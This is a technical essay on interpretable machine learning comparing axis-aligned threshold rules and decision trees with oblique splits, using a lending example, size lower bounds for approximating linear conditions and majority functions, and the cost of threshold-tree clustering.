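# Axis-aligned rules and oblique splits: what interpretable models lose when each condition may test only one attribute

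## Threshold rules, oblique splits and learned features: the basic ideas

Interpretable machine learning studies predictive models that a person can read, follow and check. The best-known are decision trees and collections of if-then rules. Practitioners favour them in medicine, finance and manufacturing, where understanding a prediction often matters as much as its accuracy (Upadhya and Cohen, *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, 2025).

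In most of these models, each condition compares one attribute, meaning an input variable as it was recorded, with a fixed number, as in "income is at least 40,000" or "age is under 65". These models cannot directly express a condition that combines attributes, such as "income minus twice the debt is at least 10,000", so it must be approximated with many simpler conditions. The two main ways around this are oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of attributes, and feature transformations, which compute new variables from the attributes before any rule applies. Both give up some of the simplicity that made rules attractive, and researchers disagree about how much.

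Researchers have used decision trees since the 1960s, and oblique splits came about two decades later. In 1984 Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published the book that introduced CART (classification and regression trees), still the standard method for growing a tree from data. CART normally tests one attribute at a time, but the book's fifth chapter also gave the first method for growing oblique trees, which splits on linear combinations of attributes. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg give this history in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. They published their own system, OC1, in 1994, and preferred the word "oblique" to "multivariate" because "multivariate" also covers curved surfaces.

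### Conditions, conjunctions and boxes

A lender might decide whether to approve a loan using two attributes, the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in dollars. Each applicant is then a point on a graph with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis.

A *threshold condition* compares one attribute with a fixed value. The condition "income is at least 40,000" selects the points on or to the right of a vertical line on the graph. A condition on debt uses a horizontal line. Because the line is always parallel to an axis, these conditions are also called "axis-aligned" or "axis-parallel".

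A *conjunction* joins several conditions with AND. For example, "income is at least 40,000 AND debt is at most 15,000" keeps the points to the right of one line and below another. These points form a rectangle with a corner at (40,000, 15,000), open on the right because income has no upper limit. Further conditions can only move a side inward or add a missing one. A conjunction of any length reduces to at most one lower and one upper limit per attribute, so with two attributes the cases that satisfy it fill a rectangle. With three attributes the shape is a brick, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. The term "box" covers all of these shapes.

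### Trees, rule sets and additive rule ensembles

A *decision tree* arranges conditions in a branching order. The lender's tree might start with "income is at least 40,000" and refuse everyone below that. Those who pass are approved if their debt is at most 15,000. Applicants with more debt must pass two further tests, income of at least 60,000 and then debt of at most 25,000. The tree has five endpoints, or leaves. Each path from the top to a leaf is a conjunction, as *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits* (Landi, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) sets out formally. Each leaf therefore covers a box, and the five boxes fill the graph without overlapping. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a similar tree for credit applications, grown on simulated data. It refuses anyone who already has a loan or has a balance under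 10,354.5, and approves the rest only if they are older than 26.5.

A *rule set* drops the branching order and lists conjunctions side by side. The lender approves if income is at least 40,000 and debt at most 15,000; approves if income is at least 60,000 and debt at most 25,000; and otherwise refuses. These decisions match the tree's, but the two boxes now overlap (an applicant with an income of 70,000 and a debt of 10,000 is in both). Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, show why overlapping rules can always be rewritten as non-overlapping ones. Two overlapping conjunctions *p* and *q* cover the same cases as "*p*" together with "*q* AND NOT *p*", which do not overlap, though "*q* AND NOT *p*" may require several boxes.

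An *additive rule ensemble* gives each rule a number of points and adds up the points of the rules that a case satisfies. In the notation of Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, the score is

f(x) = β₀ + β₁q₁(x) + … + βᵣqᵣ(x),

where qᵢ(x) is 1 if case x satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, and β₀ is a starting score that everyone receives. Suppose the lender starts everyone at −2, then adds 3 points for income of at least 40,000 with debt of at most 15,000, 2 points for income of at least 60,000, and 1 point for debt of at most 25,000. Approving every positive total gives the same decisions as before. The total also carries a degree of confidence. Under the usual logistic conversion, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), a total of 1 becomes a probability of 0.73 and a total of 4 becomes 0.98.

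Rules in this format can overlap, so a few simple ones can combine into complicated behaviour. The leaves of a single tree never share a case, which Behzadimanesh and colleagues consider a disadvantage of trees. Their formula also covers random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees into one prediction. People seldom call those models interpretable, because they are so large.

All these are *axis-aligned models* as long as every condition in them is a threshold condition.

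### Oblique splits

An *oblique split* tests a weighted sum of the attributes against a fixed value:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d ≥ t.

With weights 1 for income and −2 for debt, and t = 10,000, the lender approves whenever income minus twice the debt is at least 10,000. The boundary is now a slanted line. Setting every weight but one to zero gives a threshold condition again, so oblique models include axis-aligned ones as a special case. A conjunction of oblique conditions covers a polyhedron, whose flat sides can be at any angle, instead of a box.

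The slanted line in the example passes through the corners of both boxes in the rule set, (40,000, 15,000) and (60,000, 25,000). Both boxes lie on its approval side, but they leave gaps. An applicant with an income of 55,000 and a debt of 20,000 scores 15,000 on the oblique test and passes, yet belongs to neither box. The lender can add boxes to fill the gaps, but with any finite number of boxes the edge of the approved region is a staircase with smaller steps, not a straight line. Murthy and colleagues drew this picture in 1994.

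With two attributes an oblique split is short. With forty it may carry forty weights, which is why most work on readable models asks for *sparse* oblique splits, in which only a few weights differ from zero. Upadhya and Cohen define a family of trees by a limit M on that number. At M = 1 the tree is axis-aligned. At M = 2 each split is still a line on a flat graph that a reader can look at. Landi and colleagues restrict their own oblique splits to exactly two attributes, to keep the rules simple enough to interpret. (Finding good weights is also a much harder computation than finding a good threshold.)

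A rule can produce an oblique boundary without mentioning a sum. Landi and colleagues describe trees that send a case left or right according to which of two example cases it resembles more. Suppose one example is an approved applicant with an income of 45,000 and a debt of 5,000, and the other is a refused applicant with an income of 35,000 and a debt of 25,000. If resemblance means straight-line distance on the graph, an applicant is at least as close to the first example exactly when their income minus twice their debt is at least 10,000. The same boundary can therefore be described by comparison with two examples or by a weighted sum, and a person might find one description far easier than the other.

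### Changing the variables instead of the rules

The lender could also keep the threshold format and have an analyst add a new variable z, equal to income minus twice the debt. The threshold condition "z is at least 10,000" is the same inequality as the oblique split, so it gives the same decision for every applicant.

A *feature transformation* is any function that computes new variables from the attributes. If it is linear, a table of weights H describes it completely, and the j-th new variable is H₁ⱼx₁ + … + H_dⱼx_d. A threshold on that variable is therefore an oblique split on the original attributes, with the j-th column of H as its weights. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (Rauniyar, 2025) builds a method on this identity, training ordinary axis-aligned trees on transformed data to get slanted boundaries. Conversely, any oblique tree is equivalent to a threshold tree on linearly transformed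 features, where each node's weights form a column of H.

Methods differ in how freely they choose the directions of their splits. Rauniyar's method computes a single square table for the whole forest, so with d attributes, all the trees share at most d directions. Rotation Forest, an older method, computes a new table for each tree. Other methods fit new weights at every node.

A tree printed in terms of z looks as short as any other threshold tree, but a reader who does not know how z is computed learns little from it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes the general point that reading a model part by part requires inputs that are themselves interpretable, which rules out some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features.

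Logarithms let oblique splits express conditions on products and ratios, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. The lender's rule, "debt is at most 0.4 times income", can be written without them because its boundary is already a straight line through the origin. Body-mass index divides weight by the square of height, so its boundary on a graph of weight against height is a curve. Taking logarithms of both attributes makes the boundary straight, with coefficients of 1 for weight and −2 for height. Behzadimanesh and colleagues fitted both threshold and oblique rules to American health-survey data on diabetes. With log-transformed attributes, the oblique model learned ratio conditions that stand in for body-mass index. It fitted the data about as well as the threshold model and used a simpler ensemble.

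Weighted sums are only one of three ways to loosen a threshold condition, and the three give up different things.

The mildest replaces the threshold with a curved function of a single attribute. A lender who distrusts both heavy borrowers and applicants who have never borrowed might want debt between 1,000 and 15,000. A threshold tree needs two splits for that, while the kind of tree Upadhya and Cohen propose needs one node, which a reader can inspect as a plotted curve. On their toy dataset, two such nodes replaced six threshold splits. The curve helps only if it changes direction, because a function that only rises or only falls picks out the same cases as a plain threshold. All the boundaries are still parallel to the axes, so no condition can combine income and debt.

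A weighted sum combines several attributes, but someone has to read the weights. An arbitrary learned function is the most flexible. Landi and colleagues list earlier trees in which a neural network at each node computes the quantity to test. The boundary can then take almost any shape, but the condition no longer has a short written form. Upadhya and Cohen allow something between a weighted sum and an arbitrary function: a free-form function of two attributes, which a reader can view as a heat map.

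### Trade-offs between attributes

Under the rule "income is at least 40,000 AND debt is at most 15,000", an applicant who earns 400,000 and owes 15,001 fails, while one who earns 40,000 and owes 15,000 passes. In a conjunction of thresholds, a surplus on one attribute cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The oblique rule lets extra income make up for extra debt, at two dollars of income for each dollar of debt. In general, the ratio of two weights in an oblique rule gives the rate at which one attribute makes up for the other.

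Research on how people choose between products or travel routes distinguishes compensatory from non-compensatory strategies. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (2022) quotes a textbook definition by Yoon and Hwang, in which a strategy is compensatory "if trade-offs among attribute values are permitted" and non-compensatory otherwise. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) classes rules built with AND or with OR as non-compensatory. It models the compensatory alternative as a weighted sum that must reach zero, which is an oblique split. Brathwaite and colleagues classify decision trees as non-compensatory, since a tree amounts to a list of AND rules joined by OR.

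Several boxes together can approximate a trade-off. The lender's two rules allow a debt of 15,000 at an income of 40,000 and 25,000 at 60,000, so the debt limit rises with income, but in a single jump. In the additive ensemble, the two points for a high income partly make up for missing the three-point rule. A careful reader can estimate the rate of the trade-off from the corners of the boxes, but no individual rule contains it, and an applicant with an income just under 60,000 is still held to the lower debt limit.

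Whether this is a defect depends on the decision. A lender may have a debt limit that applies however high the applicant's income is, in which case the conjunction is the correct model and the weighted sum is wrong. People often choose this way too. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) cites a substantial literature in which people reject options that do badly on one critical attribute, whatever their other merits, and proposes an intermediate model in which gains offset losses only up to a tolerance. Brathwaite and colleagues studied who cycles in the San Francisco Bay Area with a model that uses a tree to sort cases into groups and a weighted-sum model of choice within each group. They found that this model was over 1,000 times more likely than a standard weighted-sum model to be the closer of the two to the true process. Since their model still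 allows trade-offs within each group, the result supports adding thresholds to weighted sums but not replacing weighted sums with thresholds.

### The case for threshold conditions

The argument for using only threshold conditions usually goes unstated. It has four premises about the individual condition and one about the whole model, and some are better supported than others.

A threshold condition can be read as a sentence in the attribute's own units, whatever the attribute. Lipton gives the example of a tree node that corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A weight in an oblique split has no such plain reading unless the attributes share a unit, as income and debt do. A sum of age and income, for instance, needs weights in something like points per year and points per dollar. Whether a threshold condition means anything to its reader is a question about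 people, and the answer depends on the attribute. Blood pressure means a good deal to a doctor, while the brightness of one pixel means little to anyone.

A threshold rule needs no arithmetic. For an applicant with an income of 53,400 and a debt of 21,850, it takes two comparisons at most, whereas the oblique rule requires doubling the debt, subtracting the result from income, and comparing the remaining 9,700 with 10,000. How much this matters to people is an empirical question, and the usual measures of model size don't account for it. Behzadimanesh and colleagues count rules, conditions and non-zero weights, much as the earlier *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025) did. By that count, the lender's two-box rule set scores 10 and the single oblique rule scores 4. They concede that the measure mainly captures the memory needed to store a model and leaves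 out the extra difficulty of mental arithmetic. Murthy and colleagues gave a similar caution about their smaller trees in 1994, noting that a tree with fewer leaves can still contain more information because each test is more complex.

Rescaling an attribute does not affect a threshold condition, provided the new scale preserves order and the threshold is converted too. If g is strictly increasing, then x ≥ t holds exactly when g(x) ≥ g(t), so the same applicants meet the condition whether the lender records income in dollars, in euros or as a logarithm. An oblique split can be kept the same after a change of currency by adjusting its weights, but taking logarithms turns its line into a curve, so anyone who uses an oblique split must also choose a scale.

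The theorem holds for a given condition but not quite for learning one from data, as Galili and Meilijson (2016) show in *Splitting matters*. Many programs place the threshold halfway between two neighbouring training cases, and the midpoint depends on the scale. Between a refused applicant earning 20,000 and an approved one earning 100,000, the midpoint is 60,000 in dollars but about 44,700 on a logarithmic scale, so a new applicant earning 50,000 would be refused on the first scale and approved on the second. The effect is small with plenty of data. In their analysis, the total error from misplacing a midpoint threshold is about 4 per cent with 10 training cases and 0.4 per cent with 100.

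A reader can check each condition in a conjunction separately, because whether it is true doesn't depend on the others. The lender can therefore tell a refused applicant precisely which requirement they missed. In a weighted sum, no single attribute passes or fails on its own. Being able to check conditions separately is a form of *modularity*. Murdoch and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model modular if a meaningful part of its prediction process can be interpreted independently of the rest. By that definition, weighted sums can also be called modular, since their contributions are separate terms, and Murdoch and colleagues' leading example is a model that adds up one curve per attribute. Threshold models lose some modularity as they grow. Upadhya and Cohen observe that when a tree tests the same attribute repeatedly along one path, readers have trouble seeing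 what it has learned about that attribute.

The last premise is that people can run such a model in their heads. *Simulatability* means how well a person can work out a model's output by hand for a given case. Behzadimanesh and colleagues assume that people can easily compute threshold conditions mentally, and Murdoch and colleagues give a persuasive example, a list of seven if-then statements for predicting stroke, learned from the records of 12,586 patients. But Murdoch and colleagues also call simulatability a very strong constraint, which models can generally meet only when the features are few and the underlying relationship is simple. Size matters more than format, and Lipton denies that rules, trees or linear models are inherently interpretable, since a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the length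 of the path that a single case follows, which in a tree may be far shorter. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of the trees in its benchmark to keep them simulatable, and it counts linear models as simulatable too.

Researchers also don't agree on how to test the premise that threshold rules are easier to follow. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a model's true output, while the paper's own survey scored multiple-choice answers. Only experiments with readers can settle whether the premise is true, and it is least plausible where it would take dozens of boxes to replace one slanted line.

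## Proofs about size: how many threshold rules replace one linear condition

No finite number of boxes reproduces the lender's slanted line exactly, so the practical question is how many boxes it takes to come close. A simple version has a complete answer. Two attributes, x₁ and x₂, each run from 0 to 1, cases are spread evenly over the unit square, and the correct label is yes whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1. One oblique split classifies every case correctly.

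### The staircase on a square

To imitate that split with thresholds, cut x₁ into m strips of equal width and give each strip one threshold on x₂. The true boundary is a diagonal that drops by 1/m as it crosses a strip, so the best threshold is the height of the diagonal halfway across. To the left of the halfway point, the tree says yes to a small triangle of cases that should get a no. To the right, it says no to a triangle that should get a yes. The two perpendicular sides of each triangle have length 1/(2m), so its area is 1/(8m²). There are two triangles per strip and m strips, which makes the misclassified area

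2m × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m).

The tree has two leaves per strip, or 2m in all. An error of 1 per cent requires m = 25, which gives 50 leaves, and halving the error doubles the number of leaves. A rule set needs only 25 rules for the same staircase, because any case that no rule covers is a no by default. The first two rules are "x₂ is at least 0.98" and "x₁ is at least 0.04 AND x₂ is at least 0.94".

No threshold tree does better on this problem. Suppose the diagonal covers a horizontal distance w inside a leaf. The leaf is a box, so it contains the whole w-by-w square around that part of the diagonal. It assigns one class to every point, so it misclassifies at least half of the square, an area of w²/2. The distances w add up to 1 over all the leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. A tree with L leaves therefore misclassifies an area of at least L × (1/L)²/2 = 1/(2L).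 For 50 leaves that is 1 per cent, the same as the staircase's error.

The construction extends to d attributes. It divides all but one of them into m parts each, which makes m^(d−1) columns, and gives each column one threshold on the last attribute. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but halving it multiplies the number of columns by 2^(d−1). With five attributes and the condition that their sum exceeds 2.5, m = 25 gives an error of about 1.1 per cent and 25⁴ = 390,625 columns. This count is for one construction and is not a lower bound. The proof for two attributes does not extend to more, and a better tree may need far fewer leaves.

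An additive rule ensemble avoids the explosion in the number of rules. With 24 evenly spaced thresholds on each of the five attributes, it has 120 rules of one condition each. A case gets one point for each threshold it passes, and the ensemble answers yes if the total is above 60. This is equivalent to rounding each attribute to one of 25 levels and adding the results. The error is about 1.5 per cent.

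All these figures assume that cases are spread evenly, and an uneven spread can require many more threshold rules. Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, remark that even a perfect tree learner can need an arbitrarily large threshold tree for simple data. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, prove an extreme version of this with two attributes. They place groups of four cases along a falling diagonal, at the points (1, −1), (2, −2) and so on. In each group, two positive cases lie a tiny distance above or to the right of the point, and two negative cases lie the same distance below or to the left. The sign of x₁ + x₂ classifies every case correctly, but a threshold on either attribute only splits the diagonal into two runs of groups, each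 half positive and half negative apart from a few cases at the ends. Each leaf can therefore beat guessing by at most four cases. With n cases and s leaves, accuracy is at most 1/2 + 4s/n, so a tree with 50 leaves gets at most 51 per cent of 20,000 such cases right. The example is artificial, because every case lies very close to the boundary.

### An exact count for yes/no attributes

When every attribute is a yes or a no, threshold rules can reproduce a linear condition exactly, and we can count how many rules that takes. For example, the condition "at least 6 of 11 hold", a format some checklists use, is the single oblique split x₁ + … + x₁₁ ≥ 6, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

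The obvious list has one conjunction for each choice of six attributes, 462 in all, and no list can be shorter. For each case in which six attributes are yes and the other five are no, the list must contain a conjunction that accepts it. That conjunction cannot require a yes from any of the other five. It must require a yes from all six, because if it left one out, it would still accept the case after that attribute changed to no, when only five are yes. It therefore requires a yes from exactly those six attributes, so each of the 462 cases needs a different conjunction.

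The argument works for any *monotone* function, one where changing an attribute from no to yes never changes the answer from positive to negative. Call a set of attributes sufficient if a yes on all of them guarantees a positive answer, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The shortest list then has exactly one conjunction per minimal sufficient set. Logicians call a list of conjunctions joined by OR a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit the result for majority to Quine in 1954. They add that no monotone function of the same number of attributes needs a longer list than majority, which is one of the simplest linear conditions to state.

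A tree therefore needs at least 924 leaves. Each path to a yes-leaf is a conjunction, and together these paths form a list that accepts exactly the right cases, so there are at least 462 yes-leaves. The answer is no exactly when at least six of the 11 attributes fail, so the same argument gives at least 462 no-leaves. The bound is exact because a tree that tests the attributes in order, and stops once six have passed or six have failed, has 924 leaves.

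| Condition | Conjunctions in the shortest list | Leaves in the smallest tree | One-condition rules in an additive ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| At least 6 of 11 | 462 | 924 | 11 |
| At least 11 of 21 | 352,716 | 705,432 | 21 |

The additive ensemble gives one point per yes and compares the total with a cut-off. It is as compact as the oblique split, even though all of its rules are threshold conditions. For yes/no attributes, then, the blow-up in size comes from having to express a sum using only AND and OR, and any format that can add points avoids it.

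### What approximation saves

A list of conjunctions can be much smaller if it may make some mistakes. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that for any fixed error rate between 0 and 1/2, 2^O(√n) conjunctions are enough to approximate the majority of n attributes, where the O stands for a constant factor in the exponent that depends on the error rate. They also proved that this is the best possible up to that constant. They proved a similar lower bound for formulas with more layers of AND and OR, and Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, proved the matching upper bound.

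Amano builds those deeper formulas from randomly drawn conjunctions, and the same method explains the saving for plain lists. Suppose a list has about 0.69 × 2^w conjunctions, each requiring a yes from w randomly chosen attributes. A case split evenly between yes and no satisfies any one conjunction with probability 2^−w, so it has about an even chance of satisfying at least one. If a few more attributes are yes, each of the w requirements becomes slightly easier to meet, and these small gains multiply. Once w is several times √n, the list accepts nearly all cases with a typical majority of yeses and rejects nearly all with a typical majority of noes, with most of the errors on near-ties.

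With 101 attributes, an exact list needs about 2 × 10²⁹ conjunctions. A random list with w = 20 has only about 727,000, but it is wrong on roughly one case in six and is still too long for anyone to read.

The proof of the lower bound for lists uses *random restrictions*, which fix most attributes at random values and leave a function of the rest. Lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023) explain that a small decision tree very probably becomes shallow under such a restriction, while the majority function does not. The switching lemma extends the method to lists of conjunctions.

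Trees gain much less from approximation. A tree that ignores two of the 11 attributes and takes the majority of the other nine still has 252 leaves, and it is wrong on 12 per cent of cases. For larger n, the growth remains exponential. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, use a theorem by O'Donnell and Servedio about *total influence*, which is the average number of attributes that could flip the answer by changing alone. If a tree with s leaves computes a monotone function, the function's total influence is at most √(log₂ s). For majority it is about 0.8√n, so an exact tree needs at least about 2^(0.64n) leaves. This is weaker than the exact count above, but a similar argument also covers trees that are only nearly right:

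1. A random case meets at most log₂ s tests, on average, on its way to a leaf. The surplus of yeses over noes (or the reverse) among the tested attributes then has an average size of at most √(log₂ s). Untested attributes cancel out on average.
2. The majority answer always matches the sign of the surplus over all n attributes, which has an average size of about 0.8√n. If a tree agrees with majority on 99 per cent of cases, its answers can lose at most about 0.06√n of that surplus.
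3. So √(log₂ s) is at least about 0.74√n, which makes s at least about 2^(0.55n) for large n.

A modest tree can approximate a linear boundary in two dimensions by a staircase with 1 per cent error, but achieving the same error for the majority of many independent attributes requires a large tree.

Allowing some error does not always make a short list of conjunctions possible. O'Donnell and Wimmer also constructed a monotone function that needs 2^Ω(n/log n) conjunctions even when 1 per cent error is allowed, where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. By their measure, majority is one of the easier functions to approximate, although it is the hardest monotone function to write out exactly.

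### When the exact boundary matters less

These bounds count every misclassified case equally and assume particular distributions of cases. Real data may have few cases near the boundary. On the unit square, a staircase of m strips misclassifies cases only where x₁ + x₂ is within 1/(2m) of 1. If no case has a sum between 0.9 and 1.1, a staircase of five strips, with ten leaves, classifies every case correctly.

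The same applies to "at least 6 of 11". When the attributes are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, 45 per cent of cases have exactly five or six yeses, so changing one answer can change the result. But if the attributes are 11 symptoms of one disease, most patients may have nearly all of them or hardly any. If every case has at least nine yeses or at most two, "at least 3 of the first 5" always gives the same result as the full rule, and a tree needs 20 leaves to represent it instead of 924.

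Moshkovitz and colleagues prove a formal version of this observation. They assume that the attributes run from −1 to 1 and that the sizes of the weights add up to 1. The data have a *margin* of γ if every case's weighted sum is at least γ away from the cut-off, here set at zero. On such data, a standard greedy method produces a tree with error at most ε and 1/ε^O(1/γ²) leaves, however many attributes there are. An additive ensemble needs only (1/γ²) × log(1/ε) conditions, up to a constant factor.

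The proof is easiest to follow with yes/no attributes. Each weight can be treated as that attribute's share of a vote (after swapping yes and no where a weight is negative). A margin of γ means that, in each case, attributes with at least (1 + γ)/2 of the vote point to the right answer. The weighted average of the attributes' accuracies over all cases is therefore at least (1 + γ)/2, so at least one attribute is right that often. This means one threshold condition always beats guessing by at least γ/2, and repeated splitting builds on this advantage.

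The theorem's usefulness in practice depends on the margins in real data, which Moshkovitz and colleagues estimated for 13 data sets. Only one could be separated by a single linear condition as it stood, so for the others they first removed the cases on the wrong side. The remaining margin was above 0.1 in only four data sets, and for three of those they had to remove between 21 and 35 per cent of the cases. At a margin of 0.001, the exponent in the bound for trees is on the order of a million, so the bound is no use for estimating how large a tree will be.

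Noisy labels also reduce the extra error of a staircase, especially when the noise is concentrated near the boundary. Suppose the chance of a positive label rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x₁ + x₂ goes from 0.8 to 1.2. Even the ideal oblique split then errs on 9.3 per cent of all cases, and a staircase with ten leaves errs on 10.2 per cent. The gap is 0.9 percentage points, compared with five without noise. Close to the line, either prediction is almost equally likely to be right, so misplacing the boundary slightly adds little error, and the extra error shrinks with 1/m² instead of 1/m. Uniform noise helps far less. If 10 per cent of labels flip at random, the gap for ten leaves only falls from five points to four.

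In lending, medicine and most other uses of readable models, the noise is probably closer to the first kind, because borderline applicants and patients have the outcomes that are hardest to predict. With only a few attributes, the number of leaves needed to match a boundary exactly is therefore a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. This is a weaker answer to the objection when many attributes each contribute a little and near-ties are common.

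### What threshold trees represent compactly

A decision tree for a conjunction of n yes/no conditions needs only n + 1 leaves, because it can stop at the first failure. *Sensitivity and Query Complexity under Uncertainty* (2025) gives this as an example of a linear-size tree, and shows that the tree needs exponentially many leaves if some values may be unknown and it must still give a definite answer whenever the known values determine one. After an unknown value, the tree still has to test the remaining conditions for a failure.

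Trees are also compact when the answer to one question determines which question matters next, as when a lender applies one income limit to employees and another to the self-employed. They can express interactions that no single oblique split can, such as "exactly one of these two conditions holds", which takes four leaves.

Threshold trees are a special case of oblique trees, so an oblique tree never needs more nodes than the smallest threshold tree for the same function. Sometimes combining attributes doesn't reduce the size. For example, either kind of tree needs four tests to pick out a rectangle in the middle of a graph, one for each side. In other cases the reduction is large, even though the target is not a linear condition. To decide whether an odd number of n yes-or-no attributes are yes, a threshold tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, while an oblique tree needs only n + 1 because it can test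 the number of yeses against successive cut-offs.

This comparison is between the smallest possible trees, which a learning program may not find. For linear conditions on yes/no attributes, Blanc and colleagues cite a proof by Fiat and Pechyony that always splitting on the most influential attribute yields an exact tree of the smallest possible size, so the 924 leaves are unavoidable. For other functions, this greedy strategy can produce a much larger tree than necessary. Blanc and colleagues construct a function with h groups of three attributes. In each group, two attributes determine whether the third gives the answer or the decision passes to the next group. Testing those two first gives a tree whose size grows in proportion to h. However, the third attribute has more influence, so the greedy strategy tests it first and has to copy the rest of the tree under both outcomes. This doubles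 the tree at every group, so its size grows exponentially with h.

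## Proofs about cost: clusters described by threshold trees

The bounds on size start from a boundary and count the leaves needed to match it. Clustering researchers instead fix the number of leaves and study how much worse the best threshold tree must be than the best unrestricted clustering. For one standard kind of clustering, the worst case is now known almost exactly.

### Two costs and one ratio

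Clustering sorts cases into groups without using labels, as when a lender divides applicants into five types. The two standard methods choose k points, called centres, and assign each case to the nearest one. In *k-medians*, the distance from a case to a centre is the sum of the differences on each attribute, and the cost is the total distance over all cases. *k-means* squares the differences before adding them, so one case ten units from its centre adds as much to the cost as 100 cases one unit away.

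Under k-means, the border between two clusters lies halfway between their centres, usually at a slant. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, note that one cluster can have k − 1 such borders, each involving every attribute. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed a more readable description, a threshold tree with k leaves, one per cluster. Each cluster is then a box, and the tree uses at most k − 1 attributes, however many the data contain.

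The loss on a data set is the cost of the best threshold tree with k leaves divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind. The *price of explainability* is the highest value this ratio can reach on any data set. A price of 2 would mean that every data set has a threshold tree that costs at most twice as much as the best clustering.

### Random Thresholds

The best upper bound for k-medians comes from a simple procedure called Random Thresholds, which uses only the centres of a good ordinary clustering and not the cases.

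1. Consider every threshold, on any attribute, that separates at least two centres.
2. Pick one at random, with every position equally likely, so that wide gaps between centres get more cuts than narrow ones.
3. Repeat inside each part that still holds more than one centre.
4. When every part holds exactly one centre, assign each case to the centre in its part.

Suppose the lender's clustering has three centres. In thousands of dollars, A has an income of 44 and a debt of 20, B has 40 and 40, and C has 20 and 20. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, which is 4 away from A and 20 away from both B and C. Every other applicant is exactly at a centre, so the ordinary clustering has a cost of 4.

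The centres span 24 units of income and 20 of debt, which gives 44 units of possible thresholds. Only an income threshold between 40 and 44 separates the applicant from A, so the first cut does this with probability 4/44. Any other first cut removes B or C, leaving A and one other centre with 24 units of possible thresholds, of which 4 again separate the applicant from A. The total probability of being separated from A is 1/11 + 10/11 × 1/6, or about 24 per cent. The expected cost is about 7.9, which is 1.97 times the original.

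Moving B and C further away makes the mistake rarer but more expensive. Suppose A is at distance 1 and j rivals remain at a large distance D. The next cut removes A with probability of about 1/(jD), and losing A costs about D, so this stage adds about 1/j to the expected cost. Adding up the stages gives

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) = 1 + H(k − 1),

where H(k − 1) stands for the sum in brackets. Gupta and colleagues proved that no arrangement of centres is worse than this. Since the average random tree costs at most 1 + H(k − 1) times the original, at least one tree does too, and the price can't be higher. The bound is 3.08 for five clusters, 3.83 for ten and 6.18 for a hundred.

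### From order k to the logarithm of k

Dasgupta and colleagues had started with a greedy method that repeatedly makes the cut separating the fewest cases from their centres. They proved that, in the worst case, using a threshold tree multiplies the clustering cost by a factor of at most order k for k-medians and k² for k-means, and at least order ln k for both. With two clusters, a single threshold at most doubles the k-medians cost and at most quadruples the k-means cost.

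Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, improved both upper bounds. Their k-medians bound, of order d ln k for d attributes, is most useful when there are few attributes. Three other groups then used random cuts. Gamlath and colleagues reached ln² k for k-medians, while Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means*, and Esfandiari and colleagues both reached ln k × ln ln k. All three analysed more complicated procedures that rule out cuts with very high cost. Gupta and colleagues showed that the plain procedure works without this restriction. They also constructed data on which every threshold tree has a cost of at least about ln k times the optimum for large k, so the k-medians bound is nearly the best possible.

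For k-means, "The Price of Explainability for Clustering" lowers the upper bound on the cost ratio between the best threshold-tree clustering and the best unrestricted clustering from order k ln k to order k ln ln k. The lower bound is of order k. The remaining gap is small, since ln ln k is below 2 for a thousand clusters, and the paper conjectures that order k is correct.

### Data that defeat every threshold tree

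The lender's three centres show only that random cuts can produce a bad tree. A tree that cuts income at 30 and then debt at 30 keeps the applicant with A and adds nothing to the clustering cost. Proving a lower bound on the added cost requires data on which every tree does badly.

A small version of Gupta and colleagues' construction has six yes/no attributes and 16 centres. One centre has six noes, and the other 15 are all the possible combinations of four yeses and two noes. Many cases lie exactly on each centre, so any good tree must give each centre its own leaf. Six more cases have a single yes each, on different attributes. The ordinary clustering assigns these six to the all-no centre, at a distance of 1 each, for a total cost of 6.

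A threshold tree has to separate the all-no centre from the other 15. Testing two attributes is not enough, because one of the 15 has noes on both. Testing three is enough, but each test also sends away the case whose only yes is on that attribute. That case ends up with a centre that has three more yeses, so its distance is 3 instead of 1. This happens to three of the six cases, and the total distance doubles to 12. A single oblique split, "at least two of the six are yes", would separate the 15 centres and keep all six cases with the all-no centre. As with the checklists, the difficulty is that thresholds can test a count only one item at a time.

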